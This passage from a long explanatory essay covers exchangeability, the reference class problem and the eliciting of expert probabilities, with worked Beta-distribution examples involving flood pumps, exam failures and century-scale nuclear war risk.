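Another commenter on *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* gave a medical example. If you show somebody a clinical trial from the Cochrane database of systematic reviews and say nothing about it, the trial is exchangeable, for that person, with every other trial in the database. If you add that it was a phase 2 trial, it is exchangeable only with the other phase 2 trials. The commenter concluded that treating trials as exchangeable is a choice about which information to use. That seems right for an analyst, who can decide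 to leave a detail out, but it is less helpful to an engineer who has already seen the crack, because her honest probability for that pump has to take the crack into account.

Exchangeability therefore varies from person to person, as probabilities do. A maintenance manager who knows each pump's history may think it absurd to treat the pumps as exchangeable, while an insurer who has only a list of serial numbers has no basis for distinguishing between them.

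### Karl and the Statistics examination

In Dawid's main example, many students each sit many exams, and you want to know the risk that one student, Karl, will fail Statistics. You know that some students are more able than others and some exams are harder than others, but you don't know which. Your probabilities for the full table of results would stay the same if somebody shuffled the names of the students or of the exams.

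You regard Karl's results on all his papers, including Statistics, as exchangeable, so the share of papers he fails in the long run is a defensible probability that he will fail Statistics. You also regard all students' results on the Statistics paper, including Karl's, as exchangeable, so the share of students who fail it is an equally defensible probability.

The two shares will usually differ. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his other papers, while 40% of the other students fail Statistics. Both figures are calculated correctly. Your probability that Karl fails Statistics should be 0.1 if you know only his record on other papers, and 0.4 if you know only how the other students did in Statistics.

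If you have the whole table, neither figure is good enough, because Karl's record doesn't reflect how hard Statistics is and the Statistics record doesn't reflect how able Karl is. You would judge his ability by comparing him with other students, and the paper's difficulty by comparing it with other papers. Suppose that students fail 20% of all papers, so the average odds of failure are 1 to 4. Karl's odds are 1 to 9, or 4/9 of the average. The odds for Statistics are 2 to 3. If ability and difficulty simply multiply the odds, Karl's odds of failing Statistics are 4/9 × 2/3 = 8/27, a probability of about 0.23. This rough method needs a third figure, the overall failure rate. It also assumes that Karl is as good at Statistics as at everything else, relative to other students. Dawid notes that mathematicians have found a general way to combine all the results in such a table, but that it is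 advanced and hard to put into practice.

He then supposes that Karl can resit Statistics any number of times. If Karl's attempts are exchangeable, the share he fails in the long run gives a third "risk". No further information about other students or papers would change it, so it looks like the true risk.

But suppose each failure lowers Karl's confidence and each pass raises it. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. Each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. Karl's probability of failing is 1/2 on the first attempt, 2/3 after one failure and 3/4 after two, the same numbers that Laplace's rule gave for the coin. The draws are exchangeable, the share of failures settles to a limit, and at the start every value of that limit is equally plausible. But the limit arises from chance in Karl's early results. It was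 not a fact about him on the day of his first attempt, so it would be strange to call it his risk of failing that day.

The urn and the unknown limit both give a probability of 1/2 for success on the first attempt, since that is the mean of a flat distribution. They agree on every later attempt too, so a bettor doesn't have to choose between them. But theta doesn't by itself separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. If the coin has a fixed bias, your uncertainty about theta is epistemic. In Karl's case, chance has yet to determine theta, so no investigation beforehand could reveal it. The same exchangeable beliefs fit both cases, and you need a view about how the results come about to tell them apart.

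### The reference class problem

The difficulty with Karl is an example of the reference class problem. Any single event belongs to many classes, the outcome's frequency differs from class to class, and the frequencies alone don't show which class to use. The pump could be grouped with all pumps of its model, all pumps at its site or all pumps more than fifteen years old.

Using the narrowest possible class of similar cases may not determine which rate to use. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within the next twelve months. A life insurer could use the death rate among people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking, drinking, diet and exercise. That rate would be useful, but it depends on which characteristics the insurer matches, and it leaves out whatever else the insurer knows about Sam. Matching on more characteristics shrinks the group until only Sam is left. Dawid sees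 no clear reason why the rate should settle down before then, at what he calls a "deep" risk, and evidence would be hard to collect because closely matched groups contain so few people.

One also can't show that a class is already narrow enough. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a paper on statistical prediction, considers a requirement that would have to hold for every way of partitioning the data, and points out that nobody could verify it with finite data. It argues that people who make predictions about many individuals at once can use statistical tools to reduce the problem across the whole set, but accepts that these tools can't solve it for one individual.

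Philosophers had usually treated this as a problem for frequentists, who define probabilities by classes. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every interpretation of probability that offers real guidance. On the classical interpretation, for example, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, so it depends on how you divide up the cases. In Dawid's example of two coins, if the cases are "no heads", "one head" and "two heads", the probability of one head is 1/3. If you distinguish the coins, there are four cases, and the probability is 1/2. A propensity also depends on how you describe the set-up. In a two-metre flood, the pump may have one tendency to fail as a pump of its model and another as a pump with a worn bearing.

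Hájek argues that treating probability as the engineer's personal degree of belief does not solve the reference class problem. If her beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, she avoids the problem, but nobody has explained why those beliefs are a good guide to action. He calls accounts of this kind "no-theory" theories. If her beliefs also have to fit the evidence of frequencies, she must decide which frequencies to use, which is the same problem again. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) applies this argument to a proposal to treat probabilities for individuals as degrees of belief instead of propensities. It argues that the change of interpretation leaves open the real question of which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs.

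Hájek offers a partial solution by treating every probability as relative to a condition. Karl's probability of failing is 0.1 given only his own record, and 0.4 given only the record on the Statistics paper. The two figures don't contradict each other because they have different conditions. But Hájek concedes that you still have to decide which one to act on.

The engineer should use the probability conditional on everything she knows, which in principle picks out one number for her. She can't read that number off a record, because she has no population that shares all the characteristics she knows about. Dawid takes roughly this position. To judge how likely a prisoner is to commit a violent act if released, he would consider everything he knew about that man and others, including people unlike the prisoner, and ask himself at what odds he would bet. The proportions in various groups would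 inform his answer but not determine it. He doesn't think there is a true individual risk to estimate.

### Exchangeable within groups

When events are not all exchangeable, the usual remedy is to sort them into groups whose members are exchangeable with each other. Statisticians call this partial exchangeability. Bernardo and Smith illustrate it with two drawing pins, one all metal and one coated in plastic, tossed in turn. Many people would judge the tosses of each pin exchangeable, but not the combined sequence. The same goes for measurements of one substance by several laboratories with different procedures. In a drug trial, each group might consist of patients of the same sex and similar age on the same dose.

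Each group then has its own theta. Suppose the engineer has records of 20 floods, with one pump exposed in each. Ten of the pumps had a silt screen, and one of those failed. Five of the ten without a screen failed. If she starts from a flat distribution and ignores the screens, her probability that the next pump will fail is (6+1)/(20+2), or about 0.32. If she knows this pump has a screen and uses only the records of screened pumps, it is (1+1)/(10+2), or about 0.17.

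She needn't treat the groups as unrelated. A statistician would often use a hierarchical model, in which the groups' thetas come from a common distribution, so the records for one group affect the estimate for another. The model pulls the estimates close together if the groups seem to differ little, and leaves them nearly unchanged if they differ a lot. The approach in the post on Gelman's blog would use such a model for Kempthorne's schools, with the records that distinguish them as predictors and the variation those records don't explain treated as exchangeable. The engineer could likewise include each pump's age as a predictor instead of sorting pumps into "old" and "new".

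All this depends on how someone chooses the groups. Suppose only one of the screened pumps was as old as this one, and it survived. The engineer could narrow the group to old, screened pumps, and with a flat distribution she would get (0+1)/(1+2), or about 0.33. The narrower group is more like this pump, but the answer depends more on the flat distribution than on data about pumps. A hierarchical model would pull the figure back towards the other screened pumps, but how far depends on how much she thinks age matters, and she can't learn that from a single old pump.

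Dawid describes basing forecasts on a few simple characteristics as a sacrifice of incisiveness for robustness. Detailed information might distinguish one prisoner from another much better, but forecasts that use it are harder to get right and harder to check against what happens. He suggests that in court, where such forecasts affect people's liberty, a law could specify which characteristics to use. Everyone would then use the same groups, though a prisoner might still appeal on the ground that the specified characteristics left out something important about him.

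Sorting into groups also doesn't settle cases like Karl's, where the groups cross. He belongs both with his own results and with everyone else's results in Statistics, and putting him in only one group ignores the evidence from the other. The same problem arises when a pump's model is reliable but its site is not. The engineer has to judge how to combine the two, perhaps by multiplying odds as in Karl's case, and she may have no records of that model at that site to check her answer against.

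## When the two kinds must be kept apart

An analyst should find out how a probability will be used before asking an expert for it. If an engineer's client has one pump, one flood and a decision to make today, a single probability, such as 0.3, is enough. The client also needs the epistemic and aleatory uncertainty kept separate if he owns several such pumps, will see how other pumps fare before he has to decide, or is planning for fifty years of floods.

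### Several pumps that share a proportion

Say a pumping station has two pumps and floods only if both fail. If the engineer knows that theta is 0.3, and the pumps have nothing else in common that might stop them both, she can multiply 0.3 by 0.3 and get 0.09. If she doesn't know theta, she has to add its variance to that product, as de Finetti's formula requires:

P(both fail) = E[theta²] = p² + Var(theta)

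With Beta(3,7), the probability that both pumps fail is 0.09 + 0.019, or about 0.109. If the pumps have the same control box, which is either watertight or not, the probability is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.3. The second pump is then worthless as a backup, because it will fail whenever the first one does. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn about this dependence, which for two pumps adds Var(theta) to the probability that both fail.

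The client may have other questions about the same pumps. Perhaps the station needs both running, or perhaps he has ten pumps in the field and five spares in store, and wants to know how likely he is to run out of spares.

| Belief about theta | Both of two fail | At least one of two fails | Six or more of ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.047 |
| Beta(30,70) | 0.092 | 0.508 | 0.056 |
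| Beta(3,7) | 0.109 | 0.491 | 0.115 |
| 1 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An analyst who treats theta as known puts the chance of running out of spares at about 5%. An engineer who gives theta a Beta(3,7) distribution puts it at more than twice that, although both expect three failures on average.

Doubt about theta lowers the risk for the station that needs both pumps. It makes the pumps more likely to work or fail together, which is bad for a client who wants one pump to cover for the other but good for a client who needs both to work. So if a calculation wrongly treats the pumps as independent, an analyst can't correct it by raising every probability a little for safety.

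The mean and variance of theta are enough to calculate the probability of each number of failures among two pumps, but not among three. Howard shows that the probability of a given number of failures in n exchangeable trials depends on the first n moments of theta's distribution, which are the averages of theta, theta² and so on up to theta to the power n. An expert can hardly supply ten of those, so in practice an analyst fits a curve, such as a beta distribution, to a few of the expert's judgements and calculates the rest from it. The probability of six failures in ten trials therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of curve.

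Spacecraft engineers meet the same problem in fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine to make a system fail. Collier and Reistle (2024), in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, consider a system that fails only if two similar components both fail. The components share an uncertain failure probability with a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.016. Using the mean for each component gives a system failure probability of 0.01. Drawing a value from the distribution, using it for both components and repeating this 20,000 times gives an average of 0.026. Collier and Reistle add that the gap widens with more uncertainty or more components, and that it disappears if the analyst draws a separate value for each component.

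Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue against using the larger number. They say that treating components as correlated because their failure rates come from the same distribution overstates the risk, and that treating them as uncorrelated is more realistic and still errs on the safe side. Whether they are right seems to depend on what the distribution describes. If it describes how failure rates vary from one component to the next, each component has its own rate, knowing one rate doesn't help to estimate another, and 0.01 is correct. If it describes an expert's uncertainty about a single rate that both components share, 0.026 is correct. The two distributions can look identical on paper, so the analyst has to ask the expert which one she meant.

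### Learning from what other pumps did

Suppose the flood reaches ten similar pumps upstream before the client's, and all ten survive. With a beta distribution, each survival adds one to b and each failure adds one to a. The engineer who held Beta(3,7) now holds Beta(3,17), and her probability for the client's pump falls from 0.3 to 3/20, or 0.15. The engineer who held Beta(30,70) now holds Beta(30,80), and hers falls only to 30/110, or about 0.27. Somebody who knew that theta was 0.3 stays at 0.3. In the control-box case, the first survival reduces the probability to zero.

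These differences can change what the client does. The standby pump costs £40,000 to hire and would prevent a £100,000 loss. If he cares only about expected cost, he should hire it when the probability of failure exceeds 0.4, so at 0.3 he doesn't. Suppose both engineers then learn that the first two pumps upstream have failed. The Beta(3,7) engineer's probability rises to 5/12, or about 0.42, so her client should now hire the pump, while the Beta(30,70) engineer's rises only to 32/102, or about 0.31, which is still too low to justify hiring it.

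The two engineers' opinions differ in what John Maynard Keynes called "weight". The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* quotes a 1921 passage about its counted and uncounted urns, in which he says that the argument for a probability of one half has more weight for the counted one. For a beta distribution, a+b is a rough measure of that weight. The new probability is an average of the old one and the observed share of failures, weighted by a+b and the number of new cases respectively. The first engineer's opinion counts as much as ten floods, so ten new floods move her halfway to the observed share. The second engineer's counts as much as a hundred, so the same shift would take a hundred new floods.

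Howard draws a conclusion about coins that many people resist. Unless you are absolutely sure that a coin is fair, seeing it land heads must raise your probability of heads on the next toss, even if you had no idea which way it might be biased. He also works through an example with nuclear plants, in which one failure in a group of plants that were unlikely to fail significantly raises the probability of a second. The arithmetic for pairs of pumps explains why. Given that one has failed, the probability that the next one will is E[theta²]/p, which equals

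p + Var(theta)/p

When p is tiny, even a small variance can matter, because it is divided by p. If the mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.003, the second term is 0.000009/0.001 = 0.009, so a single failure raises the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If an expert on rare accidents gives only her event probability, her client can't tell how much the first accident should raise it.

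This works only if the other cases are exchangeable with this one. Results from ten pumps that stayed dry are not evidence of how pumps perform in floods. The engineer must also have reached her 0.3 without using the same ten results, or she will count them twice.

### From one year to a hundred

People often take a probability for the coming year and extend it over a lifetime or a century. The physicist David Gross does this in Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’* (2026). He estimates the annual chance of nuclear war at 2%, infers that children alive today have a "mean lifetime" of about 35 years, and compares this to the radioactive decay of an atom. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' press release *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026) reports him as giving civilisation a "half-life" of 34 years. "Half-life" is the better term because,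 at a constant 2% a year, the chance of having had no war falls to one half after 34 years, while the average wait for a war is 50 years.

Physicists have measured decay rates on vast numbers of identical atoms, so they don't revise the rate when one atom survives for a century. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* explains the build-up of nuclear risk through a frequent flyer who takes 100 flights, each with a 1-in-100 chance of a long delay, which is also a rate somebody could look up. No one has such a record of nuclear war across many civilisations, so a 2% forecast is the mean of a forecaster's beliefs about a rate she doesn't know.

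David Johnston made this objection in a blog post about a graph and an article that took an expert probability of around 1% for nuclear war in the next year and derived a probability of more than 50% for the next hundred. The calculation treats each year as an independent toss of the same coin, so the chance of 100 years without war is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of war. Marginal Revolution's *Cumulative probabilities for nuclear war* (2022) shared a chart of cumulative risk by the economist Max Roser and warned against taking its figures as exact where independence is concerned. Johnston goes further, arguing that anyone who uses the coin-toss model claims to be certain of the long-run frequency and so would not change her mind whatever happened, just as someone certain that a coin is fair would still call it fair after a million heads in a row. A person who says 1%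 today, but would say less after 50 peaceful years, does not hold the beliefs that the calculation requires.

Johnston proposes treating the years as exchangeable instead, with the annual forecast as the mean of a distribution for theta, here the share of years in which a nuclear war breaks out. He compares the two methods at 5% a year, which he chose because it is high enough to show the difference clearly. The chance of 100 years without a nuclear war is 0.6% if the rate is fixed and 17% in his exchangeable model. With inputs he considers more realistic, the chance of a war within 100 years is 76% if the rate is fixed and 57% in the exchangeable model.

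Johnston used a computer program for this, but one can check the first pair by hand. Let the forecaster hold Beta(1,19), whose mean is 1/20, or 5%. Her chance of no war in the first year is 19/20. If the year passes quietly she holds Beta(1,20), and her chance of no war in the second year is 20/21. The chance of n quiet years is therefore

19/20 × 20/21 × 21/22 × … × (18+n)/(19+n) = 19/(19+n)

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. For 100 years this is 19/119, or 16%, close to Johnston's 17%. The second pair also holds up. A fixed rate that gives 76% over a century is about 1.4% a year, and Beta(1,70), which has the same mean, gives 100/170, or 59%, against his 57%.

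| Years | No war, rate fixed at 5% | No war, Beta(1,19) | No war, theta is 1 with probability 0.05, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 66% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 16% | 95% |

Like the control box, the last column assumes that war is either certain to come in the first year or never comes. That looks absurd for nuclear war, but it marks the lower limit of what a 5% forecast allows. A forecaster who says 5% for next year could consistently put the chance of war within a century anywhere from 5%, as in this column, to 99.4%.

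A commenter on Johnston's post described a less extreme case, in which you toss a coin that is either two-headed or fair, and tails means disaster. Each head makes it more likely that you have the two-headed coin. However many times you toss it, the chance of disaster can't exceed the probability you first gave to having the fair coin.

If the rate is constant but unknown, uncertainty about it always makes a long quiet spell more likely than the fixed-rate calculation suggests. At 5% a year a peaceful century is already very unlikely, so a true rate of 10% would lower its probability only slightly. A true rate close to zero would make it likely, so errors in the two directions don't cancel. Collier and Reistle found the same gap in their spacecraft models. Over 100 hours of operation, using the mean failure rate gave about the same probability of failure as averaging over the uncertain rate,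 but over 1.5 million hours it gave a higher one. Over still longer times the two probabilities converged again, since everything fails eventually.

The annual probability in Johnston's model falls because the forecaster learns that theta is probably low, not because the world is becoming safer. She begins with Beta(1,19), and after 40 quiet years she holds Beta(1,59) and gives the next year 1/60, or 1.7%, though theta itself has not changed. The seal example works the same way. If the same pump goes through one flood after another, and we ignore wear, the engineer gives it a 0.30 chance of failing in the first. If it survives, she gives it 0.21 in the second, and if it survives that too, 0.16 in the third, because each survival makes it more likely that the manufacturer fixed the fault. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) states the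 general result for lifetimes that mixing two groups with constant failure rates produces a mixture whose failure rate falls with time.

The curve 19/(19+n) also appears, in another form, in research on animal behaviour and economic choice. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* considers an animal whose stored food may be stolen, or a lender whose debtor may default. If the chance of loss per unit of time is constant and known, the reward should lose value exponentially with delay. If the chance is constant but unknown, the animal or lender should average over the possible rates. Sozou showed that, for one particular distribution of rates, this makes the value after time t exactly 1/(1+kt). Setting k to 1/19 gives the forecaster's curve.

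### Changing rates and dangers that come once

Johnston calls exchangeable models a good first step but allows that a forecaster may want something more complicated. Some comments on his post suggest why.

One objection was that the underlying risk changes over long periods. The model depends on treating the years as exchangeable, which means ignoring their order, and few people who follow arms control would do that. Gross himself thinks the annual risk has doubled since the end of the twentieth century, as treaties lapsed and arsenals grew. If he is right, quiet years under the old treaties are weaker evidence about the years ahead than the model assumes.

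If the rate can change, the chance of getting through the century depends on how long the forecaster expects today's conditions to last. Suppose that world politics is reshuffled every 20 years and a new theta is drawn from the same Beta(1,19), independently of the last one. The chance of getting through each 20-year stretch is 19/39, and the chance of getting through all five is about 2.7%. That lies between the coin-toss answer of 0.6%, for the fixed rate, and 16%, for a theta that lasts the whole century. If theta changed every year, the answer would be 0.6% again, because she could learn nothing about one year from the years before it. If she expects the risk to climb steadily, the true figure could be lower than any of these.

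Another comment concerned dangers that don't recur each year. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, most of it from artificial intelligence. The commenter called this a "step risk", which comes with a particular transition, as opposed to a "state risk", which lasts as long as some situation does. A step risk has no population of similar years, so extrapolating an annual figure makes no sense in either model.

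Suppose a dangerous transition is certain to happen once in the next 100 years, is equally likely in any of them, and has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. The probability of disaster next year is then 0.1%. A constant 0.1% a year gives a 9.5% chance of disaster over the century, close to the correct 10%, but it gives 18% over two centuries, when the correct answer is still 10%. If 50 years pass without the transition, the probability of disaster in the following year doubles to 0.2%, because the transition must now happen within the remaining 50 years. Johnston's model is exchangeable, so it would lower the probability instead.

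Commenters also asked about the reverse conversion, from a probability for a century to one for a year. An expert who says 50% for the next 100 years implies about 0.7% for the first year if she thinks the rate is fixed. If her uncertainty about the rate instead has the form Beta(1,b), it must be Beta(1,100), which implies about 1%. One commenter suspected that many long-range estimates were scaled up from short-range ones and so were too high. An exchange under the post ends with a rough rule that a 100-year forecast calls for caution if the evidence behind it is worth 100 years or less, but that the coin-toss calculation can be trusted if the evidence is worth far more. For example, Beta(100,1900) also has a mean of 5%, but it is worth about 2,000 years of evidence. It gives a 0.7% chance of a peaceful century, almost the same as a fixed 5% rate does.

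With short records, the answer also depends heavily on the part of the distribution nearest zero. Under Beta(1,19), the average wait for a war is infinite, because 19/(19+n) shrinks too slowly for its sum to converge. An expert who says "about 5%" has probably never considered whether the true rate might be one in a million, so it would be rash to rely on the longer expected lifetime of civilisation, which one commenter took to be an important consequence of such models. It is safer to ask the expert directly for a probability over the whole period that matters to the client, such as the next 50 years. She can then include whatever she believes about treaties, transitions and changing rates.

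### When the event probability is enough

An expert's event probability will do, without any account of how uncertain she is about theta, for:

- a decision that turns on one event, when nobody will learn anything relevant before making it
- the price of a single bet on that event
- the expected number of failures among several pumps, or their expected total cost if each failure costs the same, since these averages don't depend on whether the pumps fail together
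- the chance of at least one event over a long period, provided the expert gave her probability for that whole period and nobody is going to stretch or divide it

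## Choosing between a question about a proportion and a question about the event

An analyst can ask an expert what proportion of similar pumps would fail and take the mean of her distribution for it, or ask for the probability that this pump will fail. If her beliefs are consistent and this pump is exchangeable with the others, both questions give the same number, because P(X=1) = E[theta], where X=1 means this pump fails and theta is the proportion. But few experts have such numbers ready, and they answer better when they can picture what they are judging.

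Wilson and colleagues recommend asking about the proportion, theta, if you can think of a suitable population of events that you are willing to treat as exchangeable with this one. Each expert then gives quantiles for theta, the analyst fits a distribution to them, and the mean of that distribution is the event probability. For a one-off event there will often be no suitable population, "even as a thought experiment", and they then recommend asking for P(X=1) directly. In their introduction they go further, calling it "not an appropriate approach" to treat a one-off event as one of many exchangeable trials. The claim with "often" is easier to defend, because there may be hundreds of pumps similar to this one even though it will go through this flood only once.

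Wilson and colleagues write that the rule requires "we" to be willing, but they don't say who "we" are. The expert has to be included, because the exchangeability that matters is in her beliefs, not the analyst's.

### Whether an imagined population will do

An engineer can always invent a population by using a distinction from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* separates two things that people had both called probability. A frequency is the outcome of an experiment with repeated trials, and Kaplan and Garrick count it as a hard, measurable number even if the experiment is only imagined. A probability is a measure of a state of knowledge. The engineer can therefore imagine putting this pump through this flood a thousand times, call the share of failures a frequency, and describe her ignorance of that share with a probability distribution. On this approach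 every event has a theta, however unusual it is. Kaplan and Garrick call this "probability of frequency", and the National Academies panel used the same phrase for earthquake hazard results that keep epistemic and aleatory uncertainty separate.

Kaplan and Garrick, however, give a one-off event a probability without using imaginary floods. They set the probability scale with a basket of numbered coupons, which serves the same purpose as the urn of marbles, and then apply it to one-time events for which they have no frequency information. For example, you can say how likely your horse is to win tomorrow without imagining reruns of the race.

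Dawid objects to the imaginary repetitions. His example is a weather model that includes a correlation between the temperatures in Greenwich and New York at noon on 24 September 2020. That noon comes only once, so anyone who insists on a frequency has to average over repetitions of the whole history of the Earth's weather, past and future. Dawid calls this "metaphysical probability" and finds it closer to science fiction than to science, because we can observe only this universe. He still thinks imagining repetitions can help people understand a probability. He mentions a website that displays a risk as a set of symbols for your "possible futures", red where the event happens and green where it doesn't. A young woman in Athens used the same idea when researchers asked her what a 30% chance of rain meant, saying that if we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of them tomorrow.

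These positions are closer than they look, because an imagined repetition means little until someone decides what may vary between runs. If the engineer keeps everything fixed, the pump will presumably fail every time or never. Theta is then either 1 or 0, and the probability of 0.3 she gives to the value 1 is just her event probability stated indirectly. If she lets some conditions vary, theta depends on which ones she chose and how much they vary.

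So Kaplan and Garrick's experiment is useful to her when it reflects real variation, such as the variation in recorded flood depths or the slight differences between pumps from the same production line. Without such variation, Dawid's complaint holds, and she can't learn anything from the imaginary floods, though they may help her picture a probability of 0.3.

### Five checks on a population

Wilson and colleagues don't explain how to tell whether a population is suitable. An analyst can find out with five checks, most of which take a few minutes with the expert.

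He needs a description of the population so exact that two experts working separately would list the same members. Theta is a share of that population, so if one expert counts pumps whose owners had switched them off before the water arrived and another leaves them out, they are estimating different shares. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) describes the SHELF protocol, a set procedure for questioning a group of experts, which requires them all to agree on a written definition of the quantity before anyone gives a number. Otherwise, they might interpret it differently from one another or from what the client meant.

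The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, considers a question well defined if somebody with enough information could answer it precisely. "What share of the 400 pumps of this model now in service would fail if they stood in two metres of water for twelve hours?" comes close to meeting this standard. "How often do pumps like this fail in floods like this?" doesn't, because no amount of information will settle what "like this" covers.

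Once the list is agreed, the analyst can ask the engineer to imagine holding a ticket that pays £100 if this pump fails, and whether she would mind swapping it for the same ticket on any other pump on the list. If she would rather keep it, she thinks this pump is more likely to fail than the others, so the group's proportion is too low for it. If she would be equally happy with a ticket on any of the pumps, she gives them all the same probability of failing. Her probability for this pump then equals the proportion she expects to fail, because that proportion is the average of her probabilities for the individual pumps.

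Offering to swap single pumps is not enough when a question concerns several pumps at once, so the analyst should also offer to swap pairs. Suppose pumps 1 and 2 stand in the same basement and pump 9 is across town. An expert who would swap any single pump for any other may still refuse to exchange a ticket that pays if pumps 1 and 2 both fail for one that pays if pumps 1 and 9 both fail.

He can also give her a value for theta and ask, "Suppose a survey found that exactly 10% of these pumps fail. What is your probability that this one will fail?" If she answers 10%, and would also adopt any other figure he gave her, theta is what Dawid calls an expert assignment, a number you would adopt as your own probability if you learned it and nothing else. If she answers 25%, the mean of her distribution for theta is not her probability for this pump.

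The analyst can still use her answers. Suppose she goes from 10% to 25%, and from 60% to about 82%. In both cases she is giving this pump three times the odds of failure that the others have. In the seal example she gave those two proportions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so her event probability is now

P(X=1) = 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.82 × 0.4 = 0.15 + 0.33 = 0.48

when the proportion alone would have given 0.3.

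A population can pass this check without being the best one available. Karl's record on his other papers would pass if it were all you had, and so would the other students' record in Statistics. The National Academies panel considers a very long record of earthquakes, from which one could work out how often a 50-year period contains one of magnitude 6 to 7. The panel thinks that figure is reasonable to use for the next 50 years "in the absence of other relevant information", but adds that whether a rare earthquake happens soon depends largely on the present state of the crust near the site. A seismologist with measurements of that state should not adopt the long-run figure unchanged.

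When an expert refuses a swap or adjusts the proportion, she usually knows something about this case that the description of the population leaves out, and the analyst should ask her what it is. Kaplan and Garrick recall some people in Los Angeles who put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If you had asked him whether it was risky to put his hand in, he would have said "of course not". That would have been true of mailboxes in general, but anyone who knew about the snake would not have used the general figure to judge the risk for this one.

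People also mistake a group's figure for their own. Dawid quotes the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman". He thinks the number came from the website of a genetics company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. If so, it was the top of a range for a large group and reflected nothing about her except the mutation.

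Special knowledge about a person can also mislead. O'Hagan and colleagues discuss the probability that one of them will die in a road accident in the next 12 months. For somebody known only to live in England, the probability is about 1 in 20,000. It is higher if the person is between 17 and 21, and higher still if he is male. Once you add enough of the author's own details, there is nobody left to compare him to, as with Sam. But O'Hagan and colleagues suggest that road safety advice often has little effect because drivers don't think it applies to them. Drivers may believe that using a phone at the wheel is dangerous in general but that they can do it safely.

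An engineer may also feel that a pump she has looked after for years is different from the others in its group. When she names something special about it, the analyst should ask whether that feature made a difference in earlier floods, or why it should make one now. If she has no answer, the group's proportion is probably a better guide than her feeling.

He should wait to have these conversations until the experts have all seen the same evidence. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* recommends a dossier, a document that all the experts read beforehand and can add to. An engineer who finds a report of a cracked casing in the dossier may refuse a swap that she would have accepted before reading it.

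The remaining check is whether the client has any use for a proportion. Hora (1996), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in probability elicitation*, argues that the aims of a risk model should guide the questions analysts put to experts, and that the same aims determine whether an uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic. For example, an insurer who covers 500 pumping stations may treat the presence of a silt screen as something that varies from station to station, and want to know what share of the stations have one. A single station either has a screen or doesn't, so for its owner the uncertainty is epistemic, and he can remove it by sending somebody to look.

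The owner of one structure may still need to know about theta if he expects to learn more after building it. The National Academies panel says that he should decide on the mean hazard alone if he expects that mean to stay constant over the project's life. But if later evidence pushes it above a regulatory limit, he faces a costly refit, while evidence that lowers it brings only a modest gain, so he has to consider how far the estimate might move. If the limit were 0.4, two failures at similar stations would raise the Beta(3,7) engineer's estimate above it, as they did with the pumps upstream, while the Beta(30,70) engineer's estimate would need seventeen failures in a row.

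### Yes/no questions in EFSA's guidance and in SHELF

EFSA's guidance allows for both kinds of question, since it covers "quantities of interest" and "questions of interest". It describes uncertainty as the limits in knowledge that affect the range and probability of possible answers. A yes/no question has only two possible answers, so the expert only has to give the probability of one of them. A tutorial on EFSA's *Uncertainty Analysis Guidance* extends this to conclusions expressed in words, on the grounds that any well-defined qualitative conclusion answers some yes/no question.

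Variability makes yes/no questions harder to define. "Does this additive cause a rash?" has no precise answer if some people get a rash and others don't. The assessors could ask what share of people get one, which is a question about a proportion. They could also ask whether the share is above 1%, which is a yes/no question with a fixed answer, even if nobody knows it. The choice depends on what the decision is about. EFSA tells assessors who are unsure what a question means to ask the decision makers to clarify it.

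SHELF is a package of templates and software for eliciting probability distributions for uncertain quantities, and its usual questions suit a proportion much better than an event. With the quartile method, an expert gives a plausible range, then a median, then a lower and an upper quartile. If an analyst asked for these values for X, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, an expert with any event probability between 0.25 and 0.5 would have to give a lower quartile of 0, a median of 0 and an upper quartile of 1. The analyst therefore couldn't tell from these quartiles whether the expert's probability was 0.26 or 0.49.

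In *SHELF*, O'Hagan (2019) announced two additions that may help. One is a template for discrete quantities, of which a yes/no event is the simplest, and the other is an "extension method" for judging one quantity conditional on another. The engineer's reasoning about the shaft seal has that conditional form. She judged how often the pumps would fail if the manufacturer had cured the fault and how often if it had not, and gave a separate probability that it had.

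### Four cases, and what a wrong choice costs

The table applies the five checks to an unspecified bridge, a named pumping station, a fact that is settled but unknown, and an event that is the first of its kind.

| Check | A bridge of a given type, not specified | A named pumping station | Whether a wanted man is in a particular house | The first flood at a station of a new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
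| Would two experts list the same members? | Yes, once someone defines the type and the flood | Yes, for stations of its kind | Unlikely | No |
| Would she swap it for any other member? | Yes, she can't tell which bridge it is | No | No | There is nothing to swap it for |
| Would she adopt the proportion? | Yes | Only after adjusting it | No | No |
| What does she know about this case in particular? | Nothing | Its age, position and repairs | The intelligence about this house | The new design |
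| Does the client need a proportion? | Usually, because he has many bridges | If he owns others or expects new evidence | No | Only if he plans to build more |
| What to ask about | The proportion | The event | The event | The event, perhaps in parts |

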